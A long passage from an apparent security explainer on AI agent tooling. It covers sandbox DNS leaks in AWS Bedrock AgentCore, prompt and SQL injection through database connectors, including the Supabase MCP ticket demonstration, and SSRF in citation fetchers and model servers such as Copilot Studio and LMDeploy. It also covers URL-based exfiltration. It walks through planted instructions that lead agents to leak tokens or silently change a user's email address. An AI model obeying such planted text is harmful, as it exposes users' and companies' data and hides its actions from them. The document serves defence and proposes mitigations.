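BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November but withdrew it. In December, AWS decided to change the documentation instead, explaining that S3 operations need name lookup. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS closed the channel on 15 April.

Eleven days later a cloud engineer ran the same tests in each network mode. Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, reports these results:

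| Network mode | Connections that succeeded | Lookups of outside names |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anywhere | Answered |
| Sandbox | S3 only | Refused |
| VPC | Private AWS endpoints only | Answered |
| VPC with a DNS firewall | Private AWS endpoints only | Refused |

A VPC, or virtual private cloud, is a private network that the customer configures within AWS. AWS had recommended VPC mode to customers who wanted complete isolation. Gebala's VPC had no route to the internet, yet AWS's default lookup service still answered requests for outside names. Until he added a DNS firewall, which filters lookups by name, VPC mode was less isolated than the other mode. He did not send any data out this way, but the kind of lookup that BeyondTrust had used was available.

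Gebala suspects that Unit 42 may have tested what AWS now calls Public mode. That seems unlikely, because BeyondTrust found the same behaviour in Sandbox mode and AWS reproduced it. The simpler explanation is that Gebala tested after the April fix.

### Removing the network and the credentials

The direct way to prevent leaks from a sandbox is to block all its network access, including DNS lookups. Code inside then cannot send data out by itself. But its output still goes back to the model, and an agent that also has `send_email` can email that output.

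Operators often make an exception for a service that the code needs, and that exception can permit more than it appears to. In the repaired Sandbox mode, the remaining exception is S3, which attackers can use like any other AWS customer. Gebala notes that a program could in theory write to an attacker's bucket if the interpreter's role allowed it, though he did not test this. The limit that *DelegateGuard* proved would apply, because the data would leak to a permitted destination.

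Short-lived credentials are another common remedy. They limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy, and the credentials that Sonrai took were already of this kind, tied to a role session. But a program needs very little time to copy a file, and while the attacker's code is running in the sandbox it can simply ask for new credentials when the old ones expire. (AWS has also made its metadata service harder to query by accident, which helps against forged requests from outside but not against code that is already inside.)

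The role's permissions therefore matter more than its lifetime. For the research assistant, the runtime could copy the employee's spreadsheet into the sandbox and give the sandbox no role. If an agent needs regular access to cloud services, Sonrai recommends that developers write functions in advance for the operations it needs. The agent supplies only the parameters, and the credentials stay with the functions, outside the sandbox. This works if developers can predict the operations, which they often cannot do for open-ended data analysis.

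Even if a sandbox has no network access, no role and only one uploaded file, an attacker who controls the code can read that file and falsify the analysis. For example, an employee who asks for a chart of complaints could get one with the worst month missing.

### From a question to a query

A sandbox can be nearly empty, but a database connector is useful because of the data it reaches. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish two ways language models change SQL injection. A model may write SQL from a plain-language request, and untrusted content from the database may become part of a model's prompt.

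Both happen in the course of answering one question. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, traced the steps in LangChain:

1. The framework puts the user's question into a prompt, together with a description of the database's tables and columns.
2. The model writes an SQL query.
3. The framework runs the query, using the application's database account.
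4. The framework adds the resulting rows to the prompt, and the model writes an answer for the user.

LangChain offered this as a *chain*, which ran one query per question, and as an *agent*, which could run another query after reading the rows from the first.

At step 2, a user can ask for something they have no right to, and the model may write a query that fetches it. At step 4, text that someone else stored in the database reaches the model. Pedro and colleagues tested both risks on a small job-posting website they had built. The chatbot's database account had full permissions on every table, and the model was a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. They ran each attack 30 times against the chain, the agent or both. Later they added a chatbot to an existing bookshop application and loaded it with about two million real book reviews. They used this application to test four defences.

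| Attack | Success, chain | Success, agent | Defences that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | 100% | 100% | Read-only role |
| Change another user's record | 100% | 100% | Read-only role |
| Read a whole table of users | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting; preloading |
| Delete a table although the prompt forbids changes | 100% | 100% | Read-only role |
| Read another user's data although the prompt forbids it | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting; preloading |
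| Give other users a false answer through a stored job posting | 100% | 60% | Checking by a second model |
| Change another user's email address through a stored job posting | Not possible | 100% | Read-only role; checking by a second model |

### Queries that exceed the user's rights

The first three attacks needed no trickery. A user asked in ordinary English to change somebody else's phone number, the model wrote the query, and the framework ran it. This meets Siu and colleagues' condition for a confused deputy.

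Pedro and colleagues then instructed the model, in its prompt, to refuse anything that would modify the database. This worked when the attacker simply told the model to ignore its instructions, but failed when the attacker's message included a fake record showing that the forbidden command had already succeeded. They also put the logged-in user's number in the prompt and instructed the model to return only that user's data. The model did so until the attacker claimed to be another user.

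A *read-only role* is a more reliable way to prevent changes. The developer gives the chatbot only a database account that can read data but not insert, change or delete it. The database then rejects a query that would delete a table, whatever led the model to write it. Pedro and colleagues measured no significant slowdown. They used a second connection for the rest of the application so that it could still make changes.

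To keep a connector read-only, the operator has to give it a database account that lacks write permission. Some connectors instead use an account with full rights and wrap each query in a read-only transaction. If the connector accepts several commands at once, a query may be able to close that transaction and start one that allows writes.

A read-only role also doesn't stop a user from reading too much. The developer can block whole tables, but a support chatbot has to read the users table, so its access must be limited by row. Pedro and colleagues did this by rewriting the model's query before running it, replacing each mention of a sensitive table with a smaller query that returned only the rows the current user may see. A request for everybody's email address then returned only the user's own. Rewriting the query took about two milliseconds.

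PostgreSQL, the database system they used, can also enforce such row-level rules itself through its row-level security feature. The developer attaches a condition to a table, for example that the customer's region must match the employee's, and the database applies it to each query. The developer therefore doesn't have to write software that understands every possible form of SQL.

Row-level rules work only if the database has the user's correct identity. Because `query_db` uses the assistant's own password, the runtime would have to pass along the identity of the employee who asked, in a way that the model's query cannot alter. Some accounts, typically administrator accounts, are also exempt from these rules.

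Pedro and colleagues' third defence, preloading, avoids the query. The application fetches the user's own data in advance and puts it in the prompt, so the chatbot never needs access to the rest. This is practical only when there is little data, because long prompts are slow and expensive.

Another option is for the developer to write a set of *fixed queries*, such as "tickets since a given date", and let the model choose one and fill in the values. This stops the model from producing a query that nobody anticipated, but it also stops it from answering unanticipated questions, which was much of the reason for connecting a language model to the database. The values still need checking, as with the patient number in Quarkslab's assistant.

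### A support ticket that steers the agent

All of these remedies concern what a user may ask for. The remaining risk comes from text already in the database. In the research assistant it could work like this:

1. An outsider files a support ticket. Below an ordinary complaint, the ticket contains text addressed to the assistant, telling it to look up the contact details of the largest customers and add them to the ticket as a reply.
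2. Some days later a sales manager asks what customers have complained about since the last release. The model writes a sensible query, and `query_db` returns fifty tickets, including this one.
3. The runtime appends the fifty tickets to the prompt, the outsider's text among them.
4. If the model follows the planted text, it calls `query_db` again, this time for the customer table. The database accepts the password.
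5. The model makes a third call, which writes the result into the ticket. The outsider opens the ticket on the support website and reads it.

A read-only role blocks step 5 but not step 4. The customer list is then in the prompt, and another tool such as `send_email` could leak it. Row-level rules tied to the manager's identity don't prevent step 4 if the manager is allowed to see every customer. Fixed queries block step 4 if none of them returns contact details. If employees need one that does for other work, the model can call it here too.

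Pedro and colleagues describe two attacks through stored text, only one of which needs the agent to run an extra query. In that attack, the more serious of the two, a job posting contained instructions to replace another user's email address. When an innocent user asked about job postings, the agent read the posting, changed the address and answered the question without mentioning the change. An attacker who controls an account's email address can often take over the account. The chain version was immune to this attack only because it ran a single query per question.

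In the other attack, a job posting contained an instruction for the model to answer that there were no jobs. No database permission can prevent this, because the user was entitled to see the postings, and the query was correct and returned the right rows.

For this case, Pedro and colleagues used a second model to inspect the rows for planted instructions before the main model received them. It caught both attacks in their tests and added about 0.4 seconds per check. They call it only a partial defence, because an attacker can also write text aimed at the second model.

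They repeated the attacks on six other models, simplifying some prompts because the originals confused weaker models. Two models were too unreliable to use as agents. Of the five that remained, including GPT-3.5, only GPT-4 resisted the email attack, and none resisted the false answer. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the email address but then revealed the attack in their answer or got stuck repeating it. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages don't show how often a current model would obey a support ticket. The results for the read-only role and query rewriting are more relevant to current models, because those defences work the same way whatever the model writes.

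### The Supabase demonstration

In 2025 a team called General Analysis demonstrated the support-ticket attack on Supabase, a widely used product that hosts PostgreSQL databases for developers. Supabase offers a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so that developers can work on their databases through an agent. General Analysis used the agent in Cursor, a code editor.

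Willison (2025) describes the scenario. A developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets, and a customer has put instructions for the agent in one of them. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root Lessons from the Supabase MCP Data Leak* sets out what each party was allowed to do:

- The customer could only create their own ticket and messages.
- The human support worker could read and answer tickets, but had no access to sensitive tables.
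- The developer's agent used an account called `service_role`, which is exempt from all row-level rules.

The agent read secret tokens from a table that neither the customer nor the support worker could open, and wrote them into the ticket, where the customer could see them. The row-level rules were in place and working, but they did not apply to the agent. As Pomerium notes, nothing in the attack violated the database's permissions.

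Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) confirms that instructions in a data field can lead an agent to put private data in a field the attacker can read. It describes this as a scenario that could arise with a default set-up, and General Analysis demonstrated it without stealing data from a real company. Willison argues that this one server supplied everything an attacker needs: private data, a way in for malicious instructions and a way to send data out. An operator who looked only for dangerous combinations of tools would have missed the risk.

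Either of two ordinary restrictions would have stopped the attack. If the agent had used a read-only account, it could still have read the tokens but not written them into the ticket. The support worker's account would have kept it from reading them at all, and was enough for the task because the developer only wanted a list of tickets.

Even with only the support worker's account, the agent could still have leaked customer data. That account can read and reply to every customer's tickets because the job requires it. An attacker could therefore plant a ticket with instructions to copy one customer's messages into another customer's ticket, and the database would allow both steps.

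## How can a citation fetcher be made to send forged requests?

The agent in the Supabase demonstration got its authority from a database account, which the developer could have replaced with one that had fewer permissions. `fetch_url` in the research assistant has no account, but anyone who can choose the address it opens can use its server's network access. This is *server-side request forgery* (SSRF), which means making a server send a request to a destination its operator did not intend. *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, in MDN's reference for web developers, gives the example of an application that fetches an image from any address a visitor supplies. If the server can open pages on the company's intranet, the visitor can open them too.

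A *citation fetcher* opens the links an AI system cites, to read, check or preview them. `fetch_url` is one, and some products run others in the background. The programs that serve models to applications often contain a similar loader that downloads any image a user links to. Several of the best-documented flaws are in these image loaders, and they apply equally to citation fetchers.

### One fetch, step by step

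Suppose the assistant opens an announcement on a supplier's website.

1. The fetcher parses the URL, which means splitting it into parts: the scheme (such as https), the host name, sometimes a port number, and the path to the page.
2. It resolves the host name by asking the domain name system (DNS) for a numeric address. A name can have several addresses, and whoever owns the name can change them at any time.
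3. A careful fetcher checks the address. Some ranges never belong to public websites. Loopback addresses lead back to the same machine, private addresses work only inside an organisation's network, and link-local addresses work only on the immediate network segment.
4. It connects to the address and sends the request.
5. The web server may answer with a redirect, which gives another URL to try. Many HTTP libraries follow redirects automatically.
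6. The fetcher returns the response to the runtime, which appends it to the prompt for the model.

The check at step 3 applies to the one address that the fetcher looked up for one host name, and it protects the company only if the request goes to that address. An attacker can get the request sent to a different address in three ways. The checking code and the HTTP library may parse the same URL differently, the name may resolve to a new address between the check and the connection, or a redirect may lead to an address that nobody checked.

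### What the server can reach

Internal services often have no login because their developers assumed that only the company's own machines could connect to them. LibreChat, an open-source chat application modelled on ChatGPT, had this problem. Its users can set up agents that call outside services, and according to *CVE-2025-69222 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the default configuration did not limit which services they could call. An agent could therefore call the application's own internal components, including the one that retrieves documents.

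On a cloud machine, the most valuable target is usually the instance metadata service, from which Sonrai's program got its credentials inside Amazon's code interpreter. With SSRF, an attacker can query this service without running a program on the machine, as long as a fetcher there will send the request and return the response.

Cloud providers have made such requests harder to forge. Microsoft's metadata service requires a particular header (a labelled line sent with a web request) and refuses any request with an `X-Forwarded-For` header, which suggests that the request came through an intermediary. The newer version of Amazon's service, IMDSv2, makes the client first obtain a session token with a PUT request. A fetcher that can send only GET requests, the type browsers use to open a page, cannot get that token. These measures work well when the attacker controls only the URL, but less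 well when the attacker can also set the headers or the type of request.

What the attacker learns depends on step 6. If the response comes back, they can read the internal page or the token in the agent's answer. A citation fetcher is particularly exposed to this because it is built to return text. In *blind SSRF*, the server sends the request but the attacker does not see the response. They may still learn something from an error message or a delay, since open and closed ports tend to fail differently. Some internal services also carry out an action when they receive a GET request, which the attacker can trigger without seeing the response.

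### Who chooses the URL

Developers of ordinary web applications have learned to distrust URLs submitted through form fields. In an agent, the model may take a URL from a user's message or a web page and write it as an argument to a tool call, where it looks like something the company's own software produced.

The fetch may also happen without any tool call. LangChain used to download images that users linked to just to count the tokens they would take up in a prompt, as described in the advisory reproduced in Corgea's *LangChain affected by SSRF via image_url token counting in ChatOpenAI.get_num_tokens_from_messages*. An operator who reviewed or required approval for every tool call would not have seen these requests, because the model did not initiate them.

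The main cases differ in who chose the URL:

| Case | Who chose the URL | Missing check | What the request could reach | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio, 2024 | The person building the chatbot | Recheck after a redirect | Metadata service, then an internal database | Microsoft updated the service |
| ChatGPT's Custom GPT Actions, 2025 | The person building the chatbot | Proper validation of the URL | Metadata service | OpenAI patched the service |
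| AgentScope, 2026 | The model | Any check on the host | Internal addresses, without returning the response | Unconfirmed |
| LMDeploy, April 2026 | Anyone who could send the server a chat request | Any check on the host | Metadata service and local services | Address check in version 0.12.3 |
| LMDeploy, July 2026 | Anyone who could send the server a chat request | Recheck after a redirect | The same | Recheck added to the source code |

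Only the AgentScope attack required the attacker to steer the model. In the other cases, the attacker sent an ordinary request or filled in an ordinary setting, so a model that refused every suspicious instruction would not have prevented the attack.

### AgentScope

AgentScope is a framework for building applications with several agents. Its image and audio tools take a URL as an argument, and the code downloaded whatever was there without checking the host. Eric-f (2026) reported the flaw, now CVE-2026-6604, in *AgentScope <= 1.0.18 Server-Side Request Forgery (CWE-918)*. In the report, the attacker asks the agent in chat to create a variation of an image and gives an internal address as the image's location. The model calls the image tool with that address, and the server sends the request.

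The attacker here is the user, but text planted on a web page could lead to the same tool call. In both cases, the attack works only if the model makes the call. The model may not recognize the request as suspicious, since it resembles any other request to edit a picture.

This is blind SSRF, because the tool passes what it downloads to an OpenAI service that expects an image and rejects anything else. An access token from the metadata service would therefore not reach the attacker. Hermes Codex's *CVE-2026-6604* explains that an attacker could still map which internal services are running, because the agent reports different errors for a refused connection, a timeout and an invalid image.

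According to NVD's *CVE-2026-6604 Detail* (2026), the vendor never responded to the report. Positive Technologies' *Modelscope · Agentscope · CVE-2026-6604* lists only versions before 1.0.19 as affected, which suggests that a later version fixes the flaw, though the vendor has not confirmed this. Until it does, operators would be wise to block the tool's access to internal addresses.

### Copilot Studio and Custom GPT Actions

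Copilot Studio is a Microsoft product for building custom chatbots. The builder can define a phrase that makes the chatbot send a web request, choosing both the URL and the headers. Microsoft had anticipated SSRF, and Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* describes how the security company got past its guard:

1. The researchers pointed the chatbot at the metadata service. The guard blocked the request, and it also blocked the same address written in a different number format and a domain name that resolved to it.
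2. They then pointed it at a public server of their own, which answered with a redirect to the metadata service. The guard had checked only the first address, so the request went through.
3. The metadata service still refused, because Copilot Studio added an `X-Forwarded-For` header automatically. But the product accepted line breaks inside the headers that a builder could set, and Tenable used these to push the unwanted header into the body of the request, which the metadata service ignored.
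4. The metadata service returned its data, and later access tokens, as a message in the chat.

One of those tokens let Tenable look up Azure resources, and among them it found the master keys to an internal database. The database accepted connections only from Microsoft's own infrastructure, which included Copilot Studio, so Tenable had the chatbot send the requests and gained read and write access. Tenable could also use the chatbot to reach other machines on the local network.

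Tenable found no other customer's data immediately accessible, but customers shared this infrastructure, so damage to it could have affected many of them. The timeline in Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF* shows that Tenable reported the flaw on 21 June 2024 and noticed fixes being deployed on 18 July. Microsoft's advisory of 6 August, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Vulnerability Led to Information Disclosure*, tracks the flaw as CVE-2024-38206 and describes its exploitation by an "authenticated attacker", meaning somebody with an account. That attacker did not have to influence a model's output, because the builder's own settings specified the request.

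A similar ChatGPT feature had a similar flaw a year later. Users can build a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT for a particular purpose, and define Actions that let it contact outside services. Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, found that OpenAI did not properly validate the URLs that builders supplied for Actions. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure*, published in November 2025, reports that he used the flaw to query the metadata service and found a way to obtain an Azure access token. The token could have given access to part of the cloud infrastructure under ChatGPT, but how much would have depended on the permissions of the identity it belonged to. OpenAI rated the flaw high severity and patched it quickly.

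### LMDeploy

LMDeploy, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a toolkit for running language models on a server, including models that accept images. When a chat request contains a link to an image, the server downloads the image and gives it to the model. Until version 0.12.3, it downloaded from any address. According to the advisory reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-6W67-HWM5-92MQ* (2026), the server also accepted connections from any network and required no API key by default. An outsider could therefore often exploit the flaw (CVE-2026-33626) with one ordinary chat request.

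Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) records the first known attack. Sysdig, a security company, set up a honeypot, which is a decoy server that exists to attract attackers, shortly after GitHub published the advisory. The first attempt came 12 hours and 31 minutes after publication. Over eight minutes, the attacker made ten distinct requests:

- They tried the metadata service, then looked for a local Redis database.
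- They had the server contact an outside address that they could watch, a standard way to confirm blind SSRF.
- They read the server's list of available functions and tried one that disconnects parts of a cluster.
- They tried three more local addresses in 36 seconds, apparently with a script.

Sysdig counts the 12 hours and 31 minutes from when the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database on 21 April 2026, but it had been on LMDeploy's own project page since 18 April. Sysdig leaves out those three days because people rarely see advisories there unless they follow the project. The figure also describes only one visitor to one company's decoys, so somebody could have attacked a real server earlier.

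Still, it shows that operators may have little time to install a fix, even when the software isn't widely used and no ready-made attack code is public, as was the case with LMDeploy. Sysdig suggests that an advisory this detailed could practically serve as a prompt for a language model to write an exploit. That is plausible, but Sysdig offers no evidence that this attacker used a language model.

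Sysdig also saw the attacker switch between two models and inferred that the attacker expected some models to refuse suspicious input. A refusal probably would not have stopped the forged request, because the server has to fetch the image before the model can process it.

The advisory lists credential theft as an impact, but its demonstration shows only that the function sends a request. An attacker might not have been able to read credentials this way, because LMDeploy expects an image, and software that tries to decode a text file as an image normally fails. Later scores for a second SSRF flaw in the same loader show similar uncertainty. OX Security's *CVE-2026-63764* gives a score of 9.2 that includes no loss of confidentiality, while VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Server-Side Request Forgery via HTTP Redirect Bypass* gives 7.7 based only on loss of confidentiality.

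That second flaw was in the fix. Version 0.12.3 added a check that resolved the host name and blocked any address not on the public internet. According to Sysdig, this check would have blocked the scan of local addresses at the end of the attack. But the HTTP library still followed redirects automatically without rechecking the address, so a public server could redirect LMDeploy to an internal address, as Tenable's server had done with Copilot Studio two years earlier. George Chen reported the flaw on 12 June 2026, got no answer, and published it 36 days later. The maintainers added a recheck to the source code two days later, on 20 July, but no released version contained it when OX Security wrote its account.

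### Checks that apply to the wrong destination

An address check can also fail before any redirect, when the URL is parsed. vLLM, another program for serving models, added SSRF protection in version 0.15.1, but it used one parser to extract the host name when checking a URL and another when fetching it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25960 Detail*, the two behaved inconsistently, so an attacker could bypass the protection with a URL whose host was read differently by the checker and the HTTP client.

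LangChain's crawler for JavaScript programs was supposed to stay on one website. *CVE-2026-26019* (CVE Reports, 2026) explains that it compared the beginning of each URL as plain text, so a different site whose address started with the same characters could pass. The crawler's output typically goes to a language model, so an internal page it reached could turn up in a summary.

In LangChain's token-counting code, an address could change after it had been checked. The developers added a check after the original flaw, but the code resolved the host name once to check it and again to fetch the image. An attacker who owned the name could answer the first lookup with a public address and the second with an internal one, which is called *DNS rebinding*. NVD's *CVE-2026-41488 Detail* describes the flaw, which LangChain's developers fixed in version 1.1.14 of the package. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41488*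 (2026) notes that the practical impact was limited because the response went to an image library and not back to the attacker.

### Exploitation of CVE-2024-27564

Attackers have also used SSRF against real organisations that run AI software. They targeted CVE-2024-27564, a flaw in the picture-fetching script of an open-source chat application called ChatGPT, made by a Chinese developer unconnected with OpenAI. In March 2025 the security company Veriti reported 10,479 attempts to exploit the flaw in a single week, all from one internet address, according to ThaiCERT's *SSRF Vulnerability in Open-Source ChatGPT Developed by Chinese Developer Exploited in Attacks* (2025). SecurityWeek named financial firms and US government organisations as the targets.

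The name caused confusion, and 10alert's *ChatGPT SSRF Vulnerability* attributed the flaw to ChatGPT itself. The number counts attempts, and one person with a script can make ten thousand. Veriti found that 35% of the affected organisations were exposed because they had misconfigured the firewalls and intrusion prevention systems that should have protected them, but this isn't evidence that anyone got in. As with LMDeploy, an attacker only needed to send the application a request, and no model had to follow an instruction.

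### The ChatGPT attributions case

Attackers usually use server-side request forgery (SSRF) to reach something that the server can access and they cannot. In January 2025 Benjamin Flesch, a German security researcher, described a way to make ChatGPT's citation fetcher send requests to any public website instead.

Qrator Labs' *How ChatGPT accidentally became a DDoS weapon* (2025) describes how ChatGPT collected information to display in its citations. ChatGPT sent a list of links to an address on OpenAI's servers, called the attributions endpoint, and a crawler visited each link to gather summaries or other details. Anyone on the internet could send the endpoint a list of links without logging in.

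According to Flesch's advisory, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT Crawler Reflective DDOS Vulnerability* (2025), OpenAI did not limit how many links a list could contain or check whether many of them led to the same website. An attacker could submit thousands of slightly different URLs that all pointed to one victim. OpenAI's servers would then send the victim one request for each link, many of them at the same time.

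This is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines send a website more traffic than it can handle. Qrator Labs quotes an estimate from The Register that a single request to OpenAI could become between 20 and 5,000 or more requests to the victim every second. Flesch's published demonstration used only 50 links, aimed at a placeholder site, so the upper end of that range is a projection based on the missing limit on links. He rated the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10, entirely for its effect on the victim's availability.

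The victim would have had trouble identifying the attacker because the requests came from OpenAI's crawler. Flesch told Claburn of The Register that a victim would see about 20 different addresses at once. Blocking those addresses would not have stopped the crawler from sending requests, according to Dataconomy's *Can ChatGPT be used for DDoS attacks* (2025). The victim's firewall would still have had to handle the requests, but the web server behind it would not have had to answer them.

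An address check would not have helped, because the victim was a public website, which a citation fetcher is supposed to visit. Each request was legitimate on its own. The attacker borrowed OpenAI's authority, in the form of its bandwidth and its crawler's good reputation among website owners.

Flesch also found that the same endpoint answered questions placed in the list where a link belonged. When he asked for the first three words of the American constitution, it returned them. Apparently, a language model behind the fetcher treated the contents of the URL field as instructions. The flood did not depend on this flaw, because it needed only one ordinary request with a long list of links.

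Flesch reported the flaw through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, by email and on GitHub. He also contacted Microsoft, whose cloud hosted the crawler, and Cloudflare, whose network stood in front of ChatGPT. He was told that one OpenAI mailbox, which the company's website listed for such reports, was no longer in use. He thought other replies were written by AI. As of 10 January, nobody had acknowledged the flaw.

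The press covered the flaw later that month. CyberScoop's *‘Severe’ bug in ChatGPT’s API could be used to DDoS websites* reports an update from Flesch that OpenAI had disabled the endpoint and his demonstration no longer worked. He said the companies had ignored or dismissed his reports until news outlets covered them. Disabling the endpoint stopped both the flood of requests and the answers to planted questions, but OpenAI would have to add the missing limits before offering the feature again.

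### Building a sounder fetcher

A fetcher can prevent most of these attacks if its checks follow the request through every step.

A citation fetcher should parse the URL once, accept only the http and https schemes, and pass the parsed result to the code that connects. This prevents the parsing disagreement in vLLM. If the operator limits the fetcher to certain sites, it should compare complete host names, which would have fixed LangChain's crawler. Parsing alone does not reveal which address a host name resolves to, and an attacker can point an ordinary-looking domain to an internal address.

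The fetcher therefore has to check every address that the name resolves to, because the HTTP library may connect to any of them. The fix suggested in LMDeploy's advisory fell short because it looked up only one IPv4 address and left the later fetch to look up the name again. The guard code in Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents, is more thorough. As reproduced on Glama, it also covers IPv6 addresses, including a type that can contain a private IPv4 address. Developers can allow local addresses, but the code still blocks the metadata services of the large cloud providers.

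Blocking internal address ranges doesn't protect services that have a public address but grant access based on where a request comes from. The database that Tenable reached accepted connections only from Microsoft's infrastructure. If a company's supplier portal admits any request from the company's own network, a fetcher running on that network can reach it, because the portal's public address passes the check.

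Next, the fetcher should connect to the address it has just checked, without resolving the name again, which closes the gap that DNS rebinding uses. UnveilTech's *SSRF defense in depth* points out that an encrypted connection has to match the website's certificate to its name, which a program connecting by IP address may no longer have. The developer has to supply the name separately, and should not turn off certificate checks instead. If the company sends its outgoing traffic through a proxy, the proxy may look up the name itself, in which case it has to check the address.

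The fetcher should turn off automatic redirects and put each redirect's URL through every earlier step before connecting. LMDeploy's second repair does this, and Pydantic AI also stops after ten redirects. Redirects from one public site to another will still pass, as they should, because websites often move pages.

None of this limits the number of requests. After the attributions case, Qrator Labs, which sells protection against floods of traffic, proposed a maximum of perhaps 10 or 20 URLs per request, a login, and delays between visits to the same site. *ChatGPT API vulnerability could enable large-scale DDoS attacks, security researcher warns* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reports similar recommendations from Flesch. Removing exact duplicates would have achieved little, because the URLs in his list all differed. The fetcher has to count visits to each website across all its users, or an attacker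 can send many short lists. An attacker can also point many domain names at one server, so it helps to count visits per IP address too. But large hosting companies put thousands of unrelated sites behind a few addresses, so a strict limit per address would block legitimate visits to those sites.

The fetcher itself also needs protection. LangChain's repaired token counter rejects images over 50 megabytes and times out after five seconds, and developers can turn image fetching off. Turning fetching off is worth considering wherever it is done only for convenience.

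The requests should carry no credentials. A fetcher for public pages doesn't need cookies, access tokens or headers that a user or model can set. Tenable could not have met the metadata service's requirements without control of the headers. Removing credentials and header control doesn't protect internal services that don't require credentials, and it doesn't stop an attacker from putting private data into the URL.

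All of these checks depend on code, and LMDeploy, vLLM and LangChain all had to correct earlier fixes. The operator should therefore also enforce limits at the network level, where a mistake in the fetcher's code doesn't affect them. Sysdig recommends that model servers connect only to model storage and logging services. That is practical for a server that doesn't need to open links, but a citation fetcher has to reach the whole public web. Its network rules can still block internal address ranges and the metadata service.

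Sysdig considers requiring IMDSv2 the most worthwhile single measure against flaws like LMDeploy's on Amazon's cloud, because a loader that only sends GET requests cannot obtain the session token. It helps less with products like LibreChat, whose users can choose the type of request and set its headers. Blocking the metadata service completely would be safer for those products.

The best arrangement for the research assistant is probably to run `fetch_url` on a separate machine with no cloud role and no route to the company's internal network. A forged request can then reach little, even if every check in the code fails. These network rules don't prevent floods against public websites, so the caps remain necessary. The rules may also allow name lookups, which happen before the fetcher checks any address and let a domain's owner see that somebody asked for it.

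Employees may also want the assistant to read the company's internal wiki. The company could provide a second tool for that, limited to the wiki and using the employee's own token. If `fetch_url` could open the wiki, a link on any public page might direct it to a wiki page.

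## How can a fetched link carry private data out?

A citation fetcher that cannot reach anything inside the company's network can still leak the company's data, because every request for a page sends the page's URL to the site that hosts it. Many sites log these URLs, so if somebody has put private data in one, whoever runs the site can read it in the log, as OpenAI explains in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026).

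Suppose the research assistant has looked up the company's largest customer and then opens a web page. The page contains planted instructions to visit another address on the same site, with the customer's name added at the end. If the assistant does so, the site's owner can find the name in the server log. The page that comes back can be blank, and the assistant may still give the employee an accurate summary with no sign of the leak. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, because the site decrypts the request.

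The path of a GET request carries information outward, as dyb argues in *The Read-Only Lie*, though developers tend to think of fetching as a way of reading. This applies even to Anthropic's web_fetch tool, which can only send GET requests and so cannot post anything to a website. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, warns that websites may keep any data passed in a URL, even when a customer has arranged for Anthropic to retain nothing.

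### Four routes out

The agent can open the URL itself or write it into its answer, where another program may open it.

| Route | What sends the request | What the user has to do | Where an operator can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own fetch | The fetcher's server | Ask something that leads the agent to the planted text | The runtime, before the fetch |
| An image in the answer | The user's browser or app | View the answer | The program that displays the answer |
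| A link preview | Usually the chat application's server | Nothing more | The preview settings |
| An ordinary link | The user's browser | Click | The program that displays the link |

An agent can send private data out in a URL it fetches itself. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) demonstrates this with an agent that could search the web and a company's knowledge base. When a user asked for a summary of a blog post, hidden instructions in the post led the agent to look up company information and send it out in the URL of a second web request. Some products ask the user before each fetch, but *Takedown* (2025), a study of coding agents, found one whose built-in fetch tool did not. That agent's prompt included the contents of open files by default, and an attacker who combined the fetch tool with other flaws could send out any file on the user's computer.

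Many chat programs display Markdown, a formatting language that can include an image by giving its address. If the model writes one, the user's browser requests the image as soon as it displays the answer, so even an agent without a fetch tool can leak data in the image's address. Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. Microsoft fixed Bing Chat that May with a Content-Security-Policy, which tells the browser where it may load images from. OpenAI added a first check in December 2023 but left it out of some apps, including those for macOS and iOS.

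Omissions like that are easy to make, because a developer has to find every program that might display the model's text. The security company PromptArmor found that OpenAI's own log viewer loaded images from logged answers, even when the developer's application had blocked those images (*OpenAI API logs unpatched data exfiltration*). Willison (2026) describes a similar case in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could email the user's own inbox without approval, and when the user opened those messages, images in them could send data out.

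Chat applications such as Slack and Telegram open links in messages to show a preview with a title and a thumbnail. The preview sends the same kind of request as a click, so private data in the link can leave as soon as the agent's message arrives. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw, an agent that people use through messaging apps, was vulnerable with the default Telegram configuration. OpenClaw users can turn previews off with one setting. Willison (2024) notes that software that posts to Slack can turn them off for each message.

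With previews off, an ordinary link can leak data only when the user clicks it. But users of an assistant that cites its sources have good reason to click, and the link's visible text may not show its address.

### The *Silent Egress* experiment

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often planted text leads an agent to leak data through its own requests. Their assistant automatically opened any URL in a user's message and added the page's title, description and text to the prompt. The model was qwen2.5:7b, a small model run on their own equipment. The prompt also contained an invented secret, such as an API key, and instructions for making web requests. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a page that contained instructions to send the secret to a second server, which recorded whatever arrived.

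They varied three things:

- where the instruction was: the title, the description in the page's metadata, the body, or the text of a link;
- whether the assistant reached the page directly or through redirects;
- whether the instruction asked for the secret in one request or split across four.

This gives 16 combinations. With 30 runs of each, there were 480 runs in total, plus 120 control runs with harmless pages.

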